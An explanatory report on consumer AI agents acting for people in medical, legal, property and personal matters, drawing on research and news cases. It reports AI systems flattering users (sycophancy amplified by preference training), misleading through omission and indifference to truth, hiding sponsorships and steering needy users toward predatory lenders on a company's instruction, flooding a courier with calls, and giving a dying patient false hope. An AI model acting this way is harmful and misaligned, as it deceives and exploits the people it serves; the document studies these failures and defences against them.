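# AI Agents That Act for People in Medical, Property and Legal Matters and in Difficult Conversations

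## What does it mean for an AI agent to act for a person?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a person with tools such as email, a web browser or a payment card. Companies began offering such agents to the public in 2025 and 2026, mostly for errands such as booking a table, returning a pair of shoes or cancelling a subscription. The same software can also read a biopsy report, answer an offer on a house, reply to an opposing lawyer or write to an estranged brother. The *user* is the person the agent acts for. The *counterparty* is the person or organisation on the other side of the matter, such as a buyer, an insurer or a friend. A *representative* is a human who does this kind of work, such as a broker or a lawyer.

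### From chatbot to agent

Every such product is built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. On its own, the model can only produce text, which a chatbot shows to the user before waiting for the next question.

An agent runs a language model in a loop. The developer gives the model a list of tools, such as searching the inbox, opening a web page, filling in a field, sending a message or paying, along with each tool's name and the inputs it takes. When the model outputs a request for one of these tools, the surrounding software runs the tool and gives the result to the model as new text. The model then produces the next step. The loop repeats until the task ends, something fails, or a rule makes the agent stop and ask. If a user wants to know what she paid a hospital last spring, an agent can search her mail, open the statements and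 add up the payments, while a chatbot without access to her records has to ask her for the figures.

Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, uses an office email to explain the difference between a chatbot and an agent. A chatbot helps with the wording, while an agent can in theory read the colleague's message, work out a reply and send it.

Memory and accounts tie the loop to a particular person. With memory, the product stores facts from earlier conversations and adds them to what the model reads later. *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta's launch post for its agent, gives a harmless example in which Muse recalls friends' dietary restrictions before sending out dinner invitations. The same mechanism would carry a diagnosis from one conversation into the next. Stored facts can also be hard to delete. Users of dots, OpenAI's agents, can ask a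 dot not to use a fact, but Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reported that they cannot delete a single memory without deleting the whole dot.

The account an agent uses matters because the counterparty sees the name on it. If an agent sends an email from the user's address, the email arrives under the user's name, and the recipient has no obvious way to tell whether the user or the agent wrote it.

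### Five levels of delegation

How much a user delegates to an agent varies widely. Five *delegation levels* cover most of the range: the agent informs, recommends, drafts, speaks to the counterparty, or makes commitments on the user's behalf. An invented case shows how the levels differ. A woman spends a night in hospital after a fall. Her insurer pays part of the cost, and the hospital bills her for the remaining $4,800, including $1,300 for a scan she does not remember having.

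She starts by asking the agent to *inform* her about what the codes mean and whether she can still object. The agent can cost her money at this level even though it takes no action and nothing leaves her screen. Suppose it misreads the insurer's letter and tells her that the deadline for an appeal has passed. She believes it and pays, losing $1,300 because she gave up on the appeal.

If she asks the agent to *recommend* a course, it has to weigh paying against disputing the scan or asking the hospital for financial assistance. The right answer depends on how much she minds a months-long quarrel and whether she wants to stay on good terms with the surgeon, whom she will see again in March. If the agent doesn't know these things, it will guess, and its advice can be wrong for her even if every fact in it is correct. A commercial interest can also influence the recommendation, for instance toward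 a particular medical loan. In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, Lindsay Owens, who heads the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, raised the concern that companies could steer users toward products that earn the company a commission.

Next she has the agent *draft* a letter, which will count as her own words. She said that she did not remember a scan, but the draft states that no scan took place. The agent may also attach her full medical history when one date would do, or concede out of politeness that she owes the rest of the bill, though she has not checked it. She can still fix all of this if she reads the letter closely before it goes out.

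She loses that protection when the agent *speaks* to the billing office, by email or by phone. A clerk asks how much she could pay this month, and the agent, which has seen her bank balance, answers $4,000. Even if she corrects the answer later, the clerk will remember the number. An agent that contacts other people can also harm them, or at least badly annoy them. Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp* describes how Mohammed Sanjeed, an AI consultant in Bengaluru, asked an assistant called Faff to arrange a courier. The request led to bookings on three platforms, and a delivery worker begged him to stop the AI calls, which were coming every minute.

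At the top level, the agent *commits* her. The hospital offers to settle everything for $3,900 if she pays today, and the agent accepts and pays. The bill would have been $3,500 without the scan, so she has overpaid by $400, and by settling she may have lost the right to dispute it.

The harms accumulate as the level rises. A misread letter at the lowest level can lead to a bad settlement at the highest, and the woman has fewer chances to notice the mistake along the way.

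### The products of late 2026

OpenAI announced an agent with "its own computer" in July 2025 in *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, a post the company now labels outdated. Mint's *Butlers at their fingertips* traces the current wave of agents to OpenClaw, a free open-source agent that went viral among technical users in January 2026. The big consumer launches followed between May and September.

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States and later added Canada. Most people can use it free, and Asianet Newsable's *META Launches Personal AI Assistant Designed To Handle Everyday Tasks* gives the paid tiers as $20 and $100 a month. Muse runs on its own computer in Meta's data centres and keeps working after the user closes the app. It reads mail and, if the user allows it, sends mail. It also fills in forms, operates a browser and pays through Link, a checkout service from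 the payments company Stripe. Meta says Muse can also "negotiate" on users' behalf, for example to sell a car for more or lower a bill.

Muse is also the product with real usage figures, though most of them come from Meta. On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people had set up accounts, according to Veiga (2026), *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. An outside estimate from the analytics firm Sensor Tower is close, at 10.9 million downloads, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*. Zuckerberg said around a quarter of users engage with Muse every day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*, which would be about 2.5 million people. He named shopping as the most common use. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with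 Muse* adds that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on the purchases Muse arranges, so Owens's worry about commissions would apply to Muse.

OpenAI released dots on 29 September, at first only to subscribers to its expensive Pro and Business Premium plans. On 2 December it opened them to the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan worldwide and extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, as it announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. A dot, too, has its own cloud computer. With approval it can sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords, and in the United States it can pay through ChatGPT Wallet. It can watch for apartments that fit a budget, or notice a price drop on a television and start the refund request. Since November, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), dots have also been able to use medical records that US users connect,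 for instance to remind them of preventive care.

The number of people using dots doesn't seem to be public. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* reports that ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, but that figure only shows how many people might try a dot.

Google's Gemini Spark was the first of the three to appear, in May 2026, but has spread more slowly. *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (Sharma, 2026) reported on 24 July that Google was extending it to its mid-priced Pro plan in the United States and to its top plan, Ultra, in most other countries, but not in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland or Nigeria. Spark's main strength is its access to the user's Google account. According to Business Standard's *Gemini Spark arrives for Google AI Ultra users*, it can search and forward mail, answer calendar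 invitations, edit documents and delete files on instruction, and it can put goods in a shopping cart through a remote browser. Engadget's *Google's Gemini Spark is an agentic AI assistant* describes recurring jobs, including a monthly search for hidden fees in credit card bills. User numbers for Spark are also missing.

Wajo, a much smaller company, sells an agent called Fo that can hand work to what Product Hunt's *Wajo* calls "agent-human teams". A person steps in when, for example, an institution has no website or blocks agents. Wajo's founder, Shivani Poddar, told CBS News that people use Fo for lost luggage, plane tickets and negotiating healthcare costs, and that the systems "are still very hybrid". Human help might be an advantage for the woman with the hospital bill, since billing offices work by phone, but it could also mean that a stranger reads her medical papers.

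Muse, dots and Spark can all reach the upper levels of delegation, with an approval step (the agent must stop until the user agrees) before sensitive actions. The companies describe permissions that apply to apps and types of action. For example, a user decides whether Muse may send email. This is a sensible way to build software, but the permission doesn't depend on what the email is about, so one granted for dinner invitations also covers a letter to an insurer.

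### Why these matters belong together

A delegation level is a poor guide to danger by itself. An agent that buys the wrong brand of coffee has committed its user to a purchase but done no significant harm, while one that only explains a scan result, and gets it wrong, may shape the last year of someone's life. The two cases differ in their *stakes*: what the user stands to gain or lose, how likely each outcome is, and whether anyone can undo it.

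Medical, property and legal matters have high stakes and outcomes that are hard to reverse, such as an operation, a completed sale or a missed filing deadline. People also face them rarely. Someone who lets an agent order groceries can see every week whether it did well, but most people sell a home a handful of times at most, and many never go to court. They have no earlier case to compare with and may never learn what a better representative would have got for them. They are also often frightened or angry, which makes it harder to check the agent's work.

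Societies have mostly handled this combination by imposing duties on human representatives. A lawyer owes the client loyalty and confidentiality. A doctor must explain a treatment and obtain consent. In many places, a property broker must put the client's interests first. An authority can enforce most of these duties by taking away the representative's licence.

Difficult conversations fit the group less neatly. Nobody needs a license to deliver bad news for someone else, although friends, relatives and clergy have always carried messages for people who could not face doing it themselves. These conversations do share the other features, since a break-up message cannot be taken back and few people get much practice at breaking up. Medical, property and legal matters can also involve difficult conversations, such as when someone has to tell the children about a prognosis, a couple sells their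 house because of a divorce, or a person sues a former friend.

There is little public evidence on how often people use agents for any of this, but there are scattered cases. Saumya Saxena, who works at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, told Mint that the assistant Instinct found a tax notice in his email, saw that he had not completed a reconciliation, asked for his credentials and closed the matter. A student in Mumbai told Mint that his assistant, Ira, phones his friends when he is busy and needs to let them know something. Ira is speaking for him in personal relationships, though so far only to pass on trivial news.

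### The case for delegating

There are good reasons to hand such things over, and for most users the main one is time. Groundwork Collaborative estimates that customer service calls, scheduling, cancelling subscriptions and similar chores, which it calls the "annoyance economy", cost Americans $165 billion a year in wasted time, fees and surcharges, CBS News reports. That is a little under $500 per person in a population of about 340 million. Neale Mahoney, a Stanford economist who co-wrote the estimate, argues that companies depend on this friction because it lets them keep collecting fees and payments that customers have forgotten. Companies benefit less from the friction if customers have software that can wait on hold for them.

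The figure should be read with caution because it comes from an advocacy group, measures the size of the nuisance rather than what agents would save, and concerns routine transactions. Agents can also create nuisance, as Sanjeed's courier found. The users CBS News interviewed are happy. Megan Roszak, a working mother in San Francisco, got $250 back on returns she would otherwise not have pursued. Kevin Newman, who runs a small business, estimates that Fo has saved him 2,800 hours. That is well over a full-time working year, so the estimate probably reflects his enthusiasm more than careful measurement.

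For more serious matters, cost and access are the better argument for using an agent. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour would use up the disputed $1,300 on the hospital bill in little more than four hours, so hiring one makes no sense. The patient is left to deal with the hospital's billing department herself, in her evenings. An agent can read every page of the file at any hour, and it can catch things she would never have thought to look for. Mint reports that Instinct, without being asked, pointed out to a consultant in Bengaluru that a vendor's draft contract did not match a confidentiality agreement he had signed earlier. Many people in the patient's position would otherwise have had no help and would have paid the bill, so a good lawyer or an attentive doctor is often the wrong comparison for an agent.

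## How can an agent misstate what is at stake?

An agent misstates the stakes when it misinforms the user about what they could gain or lose. In a lawsuit, for example, one wrong number can do a lot of damage.

Suppose a man is suing a former business partner, who offers him $40,000 to settle. If he refuses and wins, the court will award him $120,000. Continuing the suit will cost him $25,000 in fees whether he wins or loses. He asks his agent how likely he is to win, and the agent estimates 70%.

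The standard way to compare a certain sum with a gamble is to calculate the gamble's *expected value* by multiplying each outcome by its chance and adding the results. At a 70% chance of winning, fighting on is worth 0.7 × $120,000 − $25,000 = $59,000. That is well above the offer, so he refuses. But if his true chance is 40%, fighting on is worth only 0.4 × $120,000 − $25,000 = $23,000, and on these figures he should accept. Refusing because of the wrong estimate costs him $17,000 on average. He will end up either $95,000 ahead or $25,000 behind, and at 40% the loss is more likely.

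The two options are equal when p × $120,000 − $25,000 = $40,000, where p is his chance of winning. That gives p = ($40,000 + $25,000) / $120,000, or about 54%. The decision depends on whether the agent's estimate is above or below 54%. If the agent says 60% and the true chance is 90%, the error is large but doesn't change the decision, since he should fight either way. If it says 58% and the true chance is 50%, the error is much smaller, but he goes to court when he should take the $40,000.

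An agent that reports only the $59,000 also leaves out his attitude to risk, the stress of litigation and any wish to be heard in court. Comparing averages treats $40,000 in hand as equal to any gamble with the same average, but most people prefer the certain money, especially if they would have to borrow the $25,000. Even if 70% is an honest estimate, he has a three in ten chance of losing that money, and a cautious person could reasonably settle. Another year of litigation would also mean lost sleep and evenings. Risk aversion and stress therefore raise his personal break-even chance above 54%. But he may want a judge to hear what his partner did, which a private settlement would not give him, and that lowers it.

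The agent could have reached 70% in several ways, and they need different remedies.

### Facts the user did not know to give

When the man left the business, he signed a one-page paper giving up further claims. He thinks of it as a formality and doesn't mention it. A lawyer would ask, since clients often don't know which facts matter, but a language model can produce a fluent answer using only what it was told. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which is about people who go to court without a lawyer, cites a 2025 experiment by Yang and colleagues on requests with missing information. In 41.1% of cases, the models silently assumed values for the missing facts and answered.

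Tests from 2026 suggest that the habit persists. *LexPilot* (2026) gave a range of models laypeople's incomplete questions about Chinese civil cases and let them predict a verdict without asking for clarification. The testers had to rewrite the prompt to require a question before they could find out whether the models could ask a useful one. *DLawBench* (2026) simulates a legal consultation that ends in a written memo. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 included 77% of the relevant facts in its memo but scored only 0.36 out of 1 on asking follow-up questions and 0.33 on resolving the legal issues. A client could easily think such a memo was thorough because it contained most of his facts.

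Models can often recognise that information is missing if someone asks them to check. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), they recognise that a question is ambiguous but rarely ask for the missing detail, and they ask even less when they have retrieved documents to work from. This is a particular problem for agents, because their main advantage is access to the user's mail and files. An agent that has read 300 emails about a dispute may be less likely to ask about a paper document the user keeps at home.

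The same problem occurs in medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomised experiment in which people who used a language model judged the urgency of a medical problem no better than a control group, and were worse at identifying the condition. The models did well at the task on their own. People using them did poorly partly because they gave the models incomplete information.

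Models still make many errors when told to be careful. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested six models, including newer ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 171 questions from patients, and explicitly told them not to infer anything about the patient that they had not observed. Depending on the model, between 36.3% and 59.1% of answers still contained an error. More detailed background information resolved some uncertainty, mostly about the prescribed procedure, but also gave the models new material for unsupported guesses about the patient.

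### Confidence that does not match the odds

Even an agent that has all the facts must use them to estimate the chance of success. A forecaster is well *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the cases it gives a 70% chance of success do succeed. Nobody can check calibration from a single case, because a person who loses after being given a 70% chance may have been unlucky.

A model generates its stated confidence like any other text, and that confidence can differ from what the model has internally worked out. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal workings of several models and found a fairly accurate signal of whether an answer was right. The models' stated confidence followed a different internal signal, almost unrelated to the accurate one. Training may be part of the cause. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026)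 cites work by Xie and colleagues in which models trained to imitate examples tended to be calibrated, while training that rewards preferred answers made them overconfident.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models by giving them 200 multiple-choice questions and asking for a probability with each answer. It used the *Brier score*, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% about lawsuits that succeed 40% of the time will average 0.33, while one who says 40% will average 0.24. Someone who guesses at random on questions with four options and states 25% confidence will average 0.1875.

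The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer at 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models didn't always do better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367. Overconfidence isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on every type of question.

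These results are weak evidence about lawsuits, because the questions covered things like arithmetic and the exact wording of novels, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Predicting a judge may be closer to the task in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, where six frontier models had to work out which of several answers came from a teenager. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the model was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. The models' average confidence also differed a lot. If the same is true of legal odds, a 70% from one agent and a 50% from another could mostly reflect which model each company uses. This would be hard to check, because most civil cases settle and nobody learns what the court would have decided.

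### Sycophancy

The man framed his question in his own favor, writing that his partner had cheated him and that any judge would see it. Language models tend to go along with such framing. Researchers call this tendency *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

Part of the explanation is a common training method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices and can then score any answer. The developer adjusts the language model to give high-scoring answers more often. If the people comparing answers even slightly prefer those that agree with the user, the reward model learns that preference and the training amplifies it.

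*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains when this happens. In an idealised version of the training, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developer pushes for reward. If the model initially agrees with the man half the time, and agreeing answers earn one point more than correcting ones, agreement rises to 73% with β = 1 and 88% with β = 2. But if the model starts out nearly sure that he is wrong and agrees only 1% of the time, β = 1 raises agreement to less than 3%. The effect is largest when the model starts out unsure, as it often will be about who would win a lawsuit.

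Shapira and colleagues measured how often publicly available reward models score sycophantic replies above corrections. They took factual questions on which the user favours a wrong answer, and for each one they generated and scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected him. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. On the rest, corrections scored higher, and selecting more strongly for reward made the answers more truthful. Preference training therefore produces sycophancy on a sizeable minority of questions, and a user can't tell whether his question is one of them.

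The evidence on whether flattery changes what people do is more reassuring than most researchers expected. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either discussed the decision with a chatbot or decided alone. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings moved 0.22 standard deviations closer together, not further apart as they would have if those arguments had worked. Of the 249 researchers whom the two economists asked for a prediction, 82% had expected the opposite.

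This is probably because even flattering answers contained facts and objections that people had missed. When the experimenters told the chatbot to flatter more, the benefit shrank, though choices were still no more extreme than without AI. A comparison with 54 other models showed no clear rise in sycophancy over time.

This may not apply well to the man with the lawsuit, because he has been angry for two years, while the volunteers had no history with anyone in the tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves mention an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which people were less willing to repair a personal conflict after talking to a sycophantic AI than after talking to one set up to be the opposite.

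### True statements that leave a false picture

Now suppose that the agent gets the odds right. It tells the man that he has a 40% chance of winning $120,000, worth $48,000 on average, and that the offer is $40,000. These figures are correct, but the agent doesn't mention the $25,000 in fees, so he mistakenly refuses the offer. Omitting the fees makes the break-even chance of winning appear to be 33% instead of 54%.

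*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the word *paltering* for partial truths that mislead. Its example is an assistant that praises an investment fund's strong past returns but leaves out the high risk. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

The main experiment uses a shopping assistant. The user wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices, while the assistant has a table of product details. The experimenters varied whether the table showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or gave no information about the feature. They then compared a model's answers before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. For Llama-3-8b, a small open model from Meta, the share of answers claiming that the product had the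 feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the table gave no information, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the table showed that the product lacked it. Evaluators gave more than 80% of the trained model's answers the top rating.

The training hadn't confused the model about the facts. Liang and colleagues checked this by giving the model a multiple-choice question about each statement and measuring the probability it assigned to "true", which they treat as the model's internal belief. Their *Bullshit Index* is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between these beliefs and the model's statements to the user.

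The index helps separate error, deception and indifference. In an honest error, the model's claims follow its beliefs but the beliefs are wrong, so r is close to 1. In outright deception, the model systematically claims the opposite of what it believes, so r is close to −1. The index is near 0 in both cases because the claims still depend on the beliefs. With indifference, the claims have little to do with the beliefs, so r is near 0 and the index approaches 1. The index rose by 0.285 after the training, so the model had moved toward indifference.

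The man with the lawsuit would see the same 70% in all three cases. If the figure is an error, more facts or better calibration could fix it. They would do little against indifference, because the model may already have the right facts and still give the pleasing answer.

Paltering also did the most harm. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value that people got from their purchases. On their scale, the loss from paltering rose from 0.49 before training to 0.89 after it, while the loss from unverified claims stayed at a little over 0.5. This makes sense, because someone who checks each statement will find nothing false.

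The models in this experiment are small and old, and they were trained only to please people on the spot, so the percentages don't describe a product of late 2026. On a broader set of scenarios, the same training had much weaker effects, making each kind of misleading language only about 8–10% more frequent. Newer models seem to make fewer false claims but still leave things out. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus, and detected no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. But when the models brought up an airline that was paying for promotion, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. This separate test didn't compare models before and after training, so it can't show that the underlying indifference has gone away.

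### Commercial steering

Suppose the company behind the man's agent earns a fee when it refers a user to a law firm, but nothing if the man accepts the $40,000 this afternoon. A lawyer who secretly took money to keep a case going would breach the duty of loyalty to the client. An AI company could make its agent serve this financial interest with one sentence in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. If the company writes that sentence and hides it, the company is responsible for the deception, whatever happens inside the model.

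Wu and colleagues tested this. Their system prompt encouraged, but didn't require, the booking assistant to favour sponsoring airlines. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off. When the sponsor was a predatory lender, GPT-5.1 recommended it to people in need of money 71% of the time. Telling the models to consider only the customer's interests often made them recommend the sponsored flight less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it even more.

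*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. Newer models did not do reliably better. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026, chose the sponsored flight in 81% of trials, and its Qwen3.6-35B, released that April, did so in 73%.

People also follow such advice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 readers to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were treated as sponsored. When people used a search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them. Listing the sponsored books first in the chat had little effect alone, so the persuasion came from what the chatbot wrote. Fewer than one in four people who used the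 promoting chatbot noticed any steering. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered the share who picked a sponsored book only to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The stakes in this study were tiny. Most participants gave up their chosen book when the researchers offered a dollar instead, so they had little reason to resist. People would presumably think harder about a lawsuit or the choice of a surgeon, though they would also know less about the alternatives than a keen reader knows about books.

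These experiments all show what models do when a company tells them to promote something. There is no good evidence that the big consumer assistants do this today. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's advertisements are labeled and appear below the answer, and that OpenAI says they don't influence the answer. The paper found no publicly documented system that auctions space inside the generated text. But an agent that makes purchases can earn money without showing an advertisement, as Muse would under Meta's planned fee. A user who sees only the finished purchase has no list of results to compare it with.

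A short request can protect users who know to make it. When Maier and colleagues added a request for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the ten open models and from 53.0% to zero on the two OpenAI models. This defence suits the flight test because the model already had the better option, and a table makes the price difference obvious. The researchers saw no comparable remedy for the predatory lenders, which the two OpenAI models promoted to a user in financial trouble in all 200 trials.

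The man with the lawsuit could similarly ask for a table that compares settling with fighting on and lists the chance and cost of each outcome. That would make the $25,000 in fees hard to leave out, but the table would still include the incorrect 70% figure.

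## Can people rely on an AI agent for prognosis and medical decisions?

A *prognosis* is a forecast of how an illness will develop. People with a serious illness often want a single number for how long they have left to live, and a language model can produce one in seconds. As with the 70% in the lawsuit, one patient's outcome can't show whether the estimate was sound. Medicine at least has records of how long earlier patients lived, but people can easily misread what those records mean for one person.

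### What a median survival time means

Doctors usually summarise these records with the *median survival*, the time by which half of the patients had died. If the median for a cancer is 8 months, half of the patients lived longer than that, but the median doesn't show how much longer.

In a simple model, the same share of the surviving patients dies every month. If the median survival is 8 months, the share still alive halves every 8 months, so after t months it is (1/2)^(t/8). About 35% of patients are alive at 12 months and 12.5% at 24 months, so one patient in eight lives at least three times as long as the median.

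A range can also mislead, even if it sounds careful. In this model, where median survival is 8 months, a range of "six to 12 months" is right for only 24% of patients. Another 41% die before six months, and 35% live past 12.

The forecast also changes as time passes. With a constant death rate, a patient who is still alive after 8 months has an even chance of living at least 8 more. An agent that stored "8 months" at diagnosis and counted down would reach zero even though the patient may have years left.

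Real death rates aren't constant, and a median covers very different people. A 45-year-old whose tumour is shrinking and an 85-year-old with a failing heart may count toward the same figure. The figure is also somewhat out of date, because researchers can only measure long survival in people who fell ill years ago, often before the newest drugs were available. In 1982 the biologist Stephen Jay Gould learned that his cancer, abdominal mesothelioma, had a median survival of 8 months. He reasoned that he would probably outlive the median, perhaps by a lot, because he was young and his doctors had found the disease early. He described this reasoning in a 1985 essay, *The Median Isn't the Message*, and lived until 2002.

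### How well models estimate survival

Gould improved on the median by using facts about himself, and a language model could in principle do the same for any patient who supplies such facts. Few studies have tested this. In the best of them, *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) turned the records of cancer patients into short case descriptions and had GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, predict how long each patient would live. They compared its predictions with those of a random survival forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, which they had trained separately for each cancer and data set.

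The main measure was the average error in years, adjusted for patients who were still alive when the records ended. GPT-5.6 Sol is a general-purpose model with no special training for the task. For the most common type of lung cancer, in data from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, it was off by 2.35 years and the forest by 2.16. For prostate cancer in the same data, GPT-5.6 Sol did better, with an error of 5.52 years against the forest's 6.58.

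Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor the forest, though, was accurate enough to tell a patient how long they had to live. Pancreatic cancer often kills within a year, but in a second data set, from the Providence hospital network, GPT-5.6 Sol's predictions were off by an average of 2.93 years and the forest's by 2.77.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also worse than the forest at predicting which patients would die sooner, for every cancer in both data sets. The *concordance index* measures how often, in a pair of patients, the one with the worse forecast dies first. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For prostate cancer in the New York data, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.75 and the forest 0.82. The model seems to predict the typical course of a disease better than it predicts which patients will depart from it.

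The average survival curves it predicted were close to the actual ones for the first three years in one data set and the first five in the other, but after that they were mostly too pessimistic. People who go on to live a long time, as Gould did, are therefore likely to get a forecast that is too pessimistic.

The estimate's accuracy depends on what the user tells the model. With only the stage and progression of the lung cancer, the error in the New York data was 2.39 years, almost as low as with the full record. With only the treatment history, it rose to 3.00 years. Patients often know which drugs they are taking but not the exact stage of their disease, so they may leave out the most useful fact. They can also get a fact wrong. In Katie Couric Media's *What AI Gets Wrong About Cancer*, the radiation oncologist James Janopaul-Naylor describes a patient who was worried about his prostate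 cancer prognosis because he had mistyped a blood test result.

An agent that reads the medical record directly would avoid typing errors. But the record would also be valuable to others, and Zambrano Chaves and colleagues warn that insurers or clinicians could misuse predictions based on such records to deny care.

### Breaking the news

Even an accurate prognosis can hurt someone who didn't want to hear it, or didn't want to hear it that way. Many doctors learn a six-step protocol called SPIKES, which Walter Baile, Robert Buckman and colleagues published in 2000. The doctor finds a private place to talk (setting), asks what the patient already understands about the illness (perception), and asks how much the patient wants to know (invitation). Some people want every figure, while others want to discuss the treatment and leave the statistics to a spouse. Only after asking this, the doctor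 gives the news in small pieces and plain words (knowledge), then responds to the patient's feelings (emotions) and agrees on a plan with them (strategy).

A chatbot can easily start at the fourth step, because the user types a question and the model answers it. A woman who pastes in a scan report to ask what one word means may learn that her cancer has spread and read a survival rate in the same paragraph. An agent connected to her medical records could mention the result before her doctor has called. Instructing the model to ask first what she wants to know would be a simple improvement for the company to make, but the model still couldn't see if she started to cry.

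In Newswav's *AI chatbots are offering cancer patients alternatives to chemo*, Michael Foote, an oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, recalls patients arriving in tears because a chatbot had told them they had "six to 12 months to live", forecasts he called "totally ridiculous". His account doesn't include what the patients had typed or which chatbot they used, so it can't show how common this is. Even so, he and Janopaul-Naylor told Katie Couric Media that the technology has improved a lot since 2023 and that patients should use it, provided they know the pitfalls.

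False hope may do just as much harm. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told Dying Mum She Had 'Years' Left* retells an anonymous Reddit post by a woman whose mother had died of colon cancer. The woman found conversations on her mother's phone in which ChatGPT suggested that the scans might be wrong and that her mother was "more likely looking at years". When the mother asked about telling her daughter that she might die within weeks, the chatbot advised against rushing to share the news. By the time the daughter came home, her mother recognised her only about a tenth of the time. The story is unverified, and some readers doubted it. If it is true, the mother lost the chance to say goodbye.

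Lance Stone, a 70-year-old rehabilitation doctor with kidney cancer, is a more ambiguous case. His prognosis is good, but he can't keep asking his oncologist to repeat it. He says AI "will listen to that 100 times a day" and kindly tell him not to worry (*Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI*, Khaleej Times, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times). The reassurance matches what his doctor told him and evidently comforts him. But psychologists who treat health anxiety often advise against constant reassurance, since the relief fades and the urge to ask returns. The chatbot could also keep reassuring him after a worse scan if he didn't mention it.

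Anecdotes like these can't show how chatbots usually answer. For *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 53 questions about lung cancer prognosis to five chatbots in April 2026. Five health professionals rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They rated 90.6% of Gemini's answers as safe, 79.2% of ChatGPT's, 77.4% of Copilot's, 69.8% of Doubao's and 62.3% of DeepSeek's. With only 53 questions, only the gap between Gemini and DeepSeek remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

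It is hard to tell from these figures how much harm the answers would cause. Jiang and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe if it gave a definite survival prediction, caused excessive fear, or just failed to mention that AI should not replace a clinician. They asked each chatbot every question once, and the chatbots could not ask about the patient. ChatGPT ran the fairly new GPT-5.4 Thinking, while DeepSeek's model dated from March 2025. Most answers would have been hard for many patients to read, since even Copilot's, the easiest, needed roughly a tenth-grade reading level.

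*Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* (Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an AI voice system with actual patients. The system asks older people in an emergency department what matters to them, which is a more modest job than delivering a prognosis. It has five questions, beginning with what a good day looks like and ending with what would be most important if time became short. Its instructions forbid any statement about diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. Such conversations are needed, because in research the paper cites, only 37% of seriously ill older adults had ever had one with a physician.

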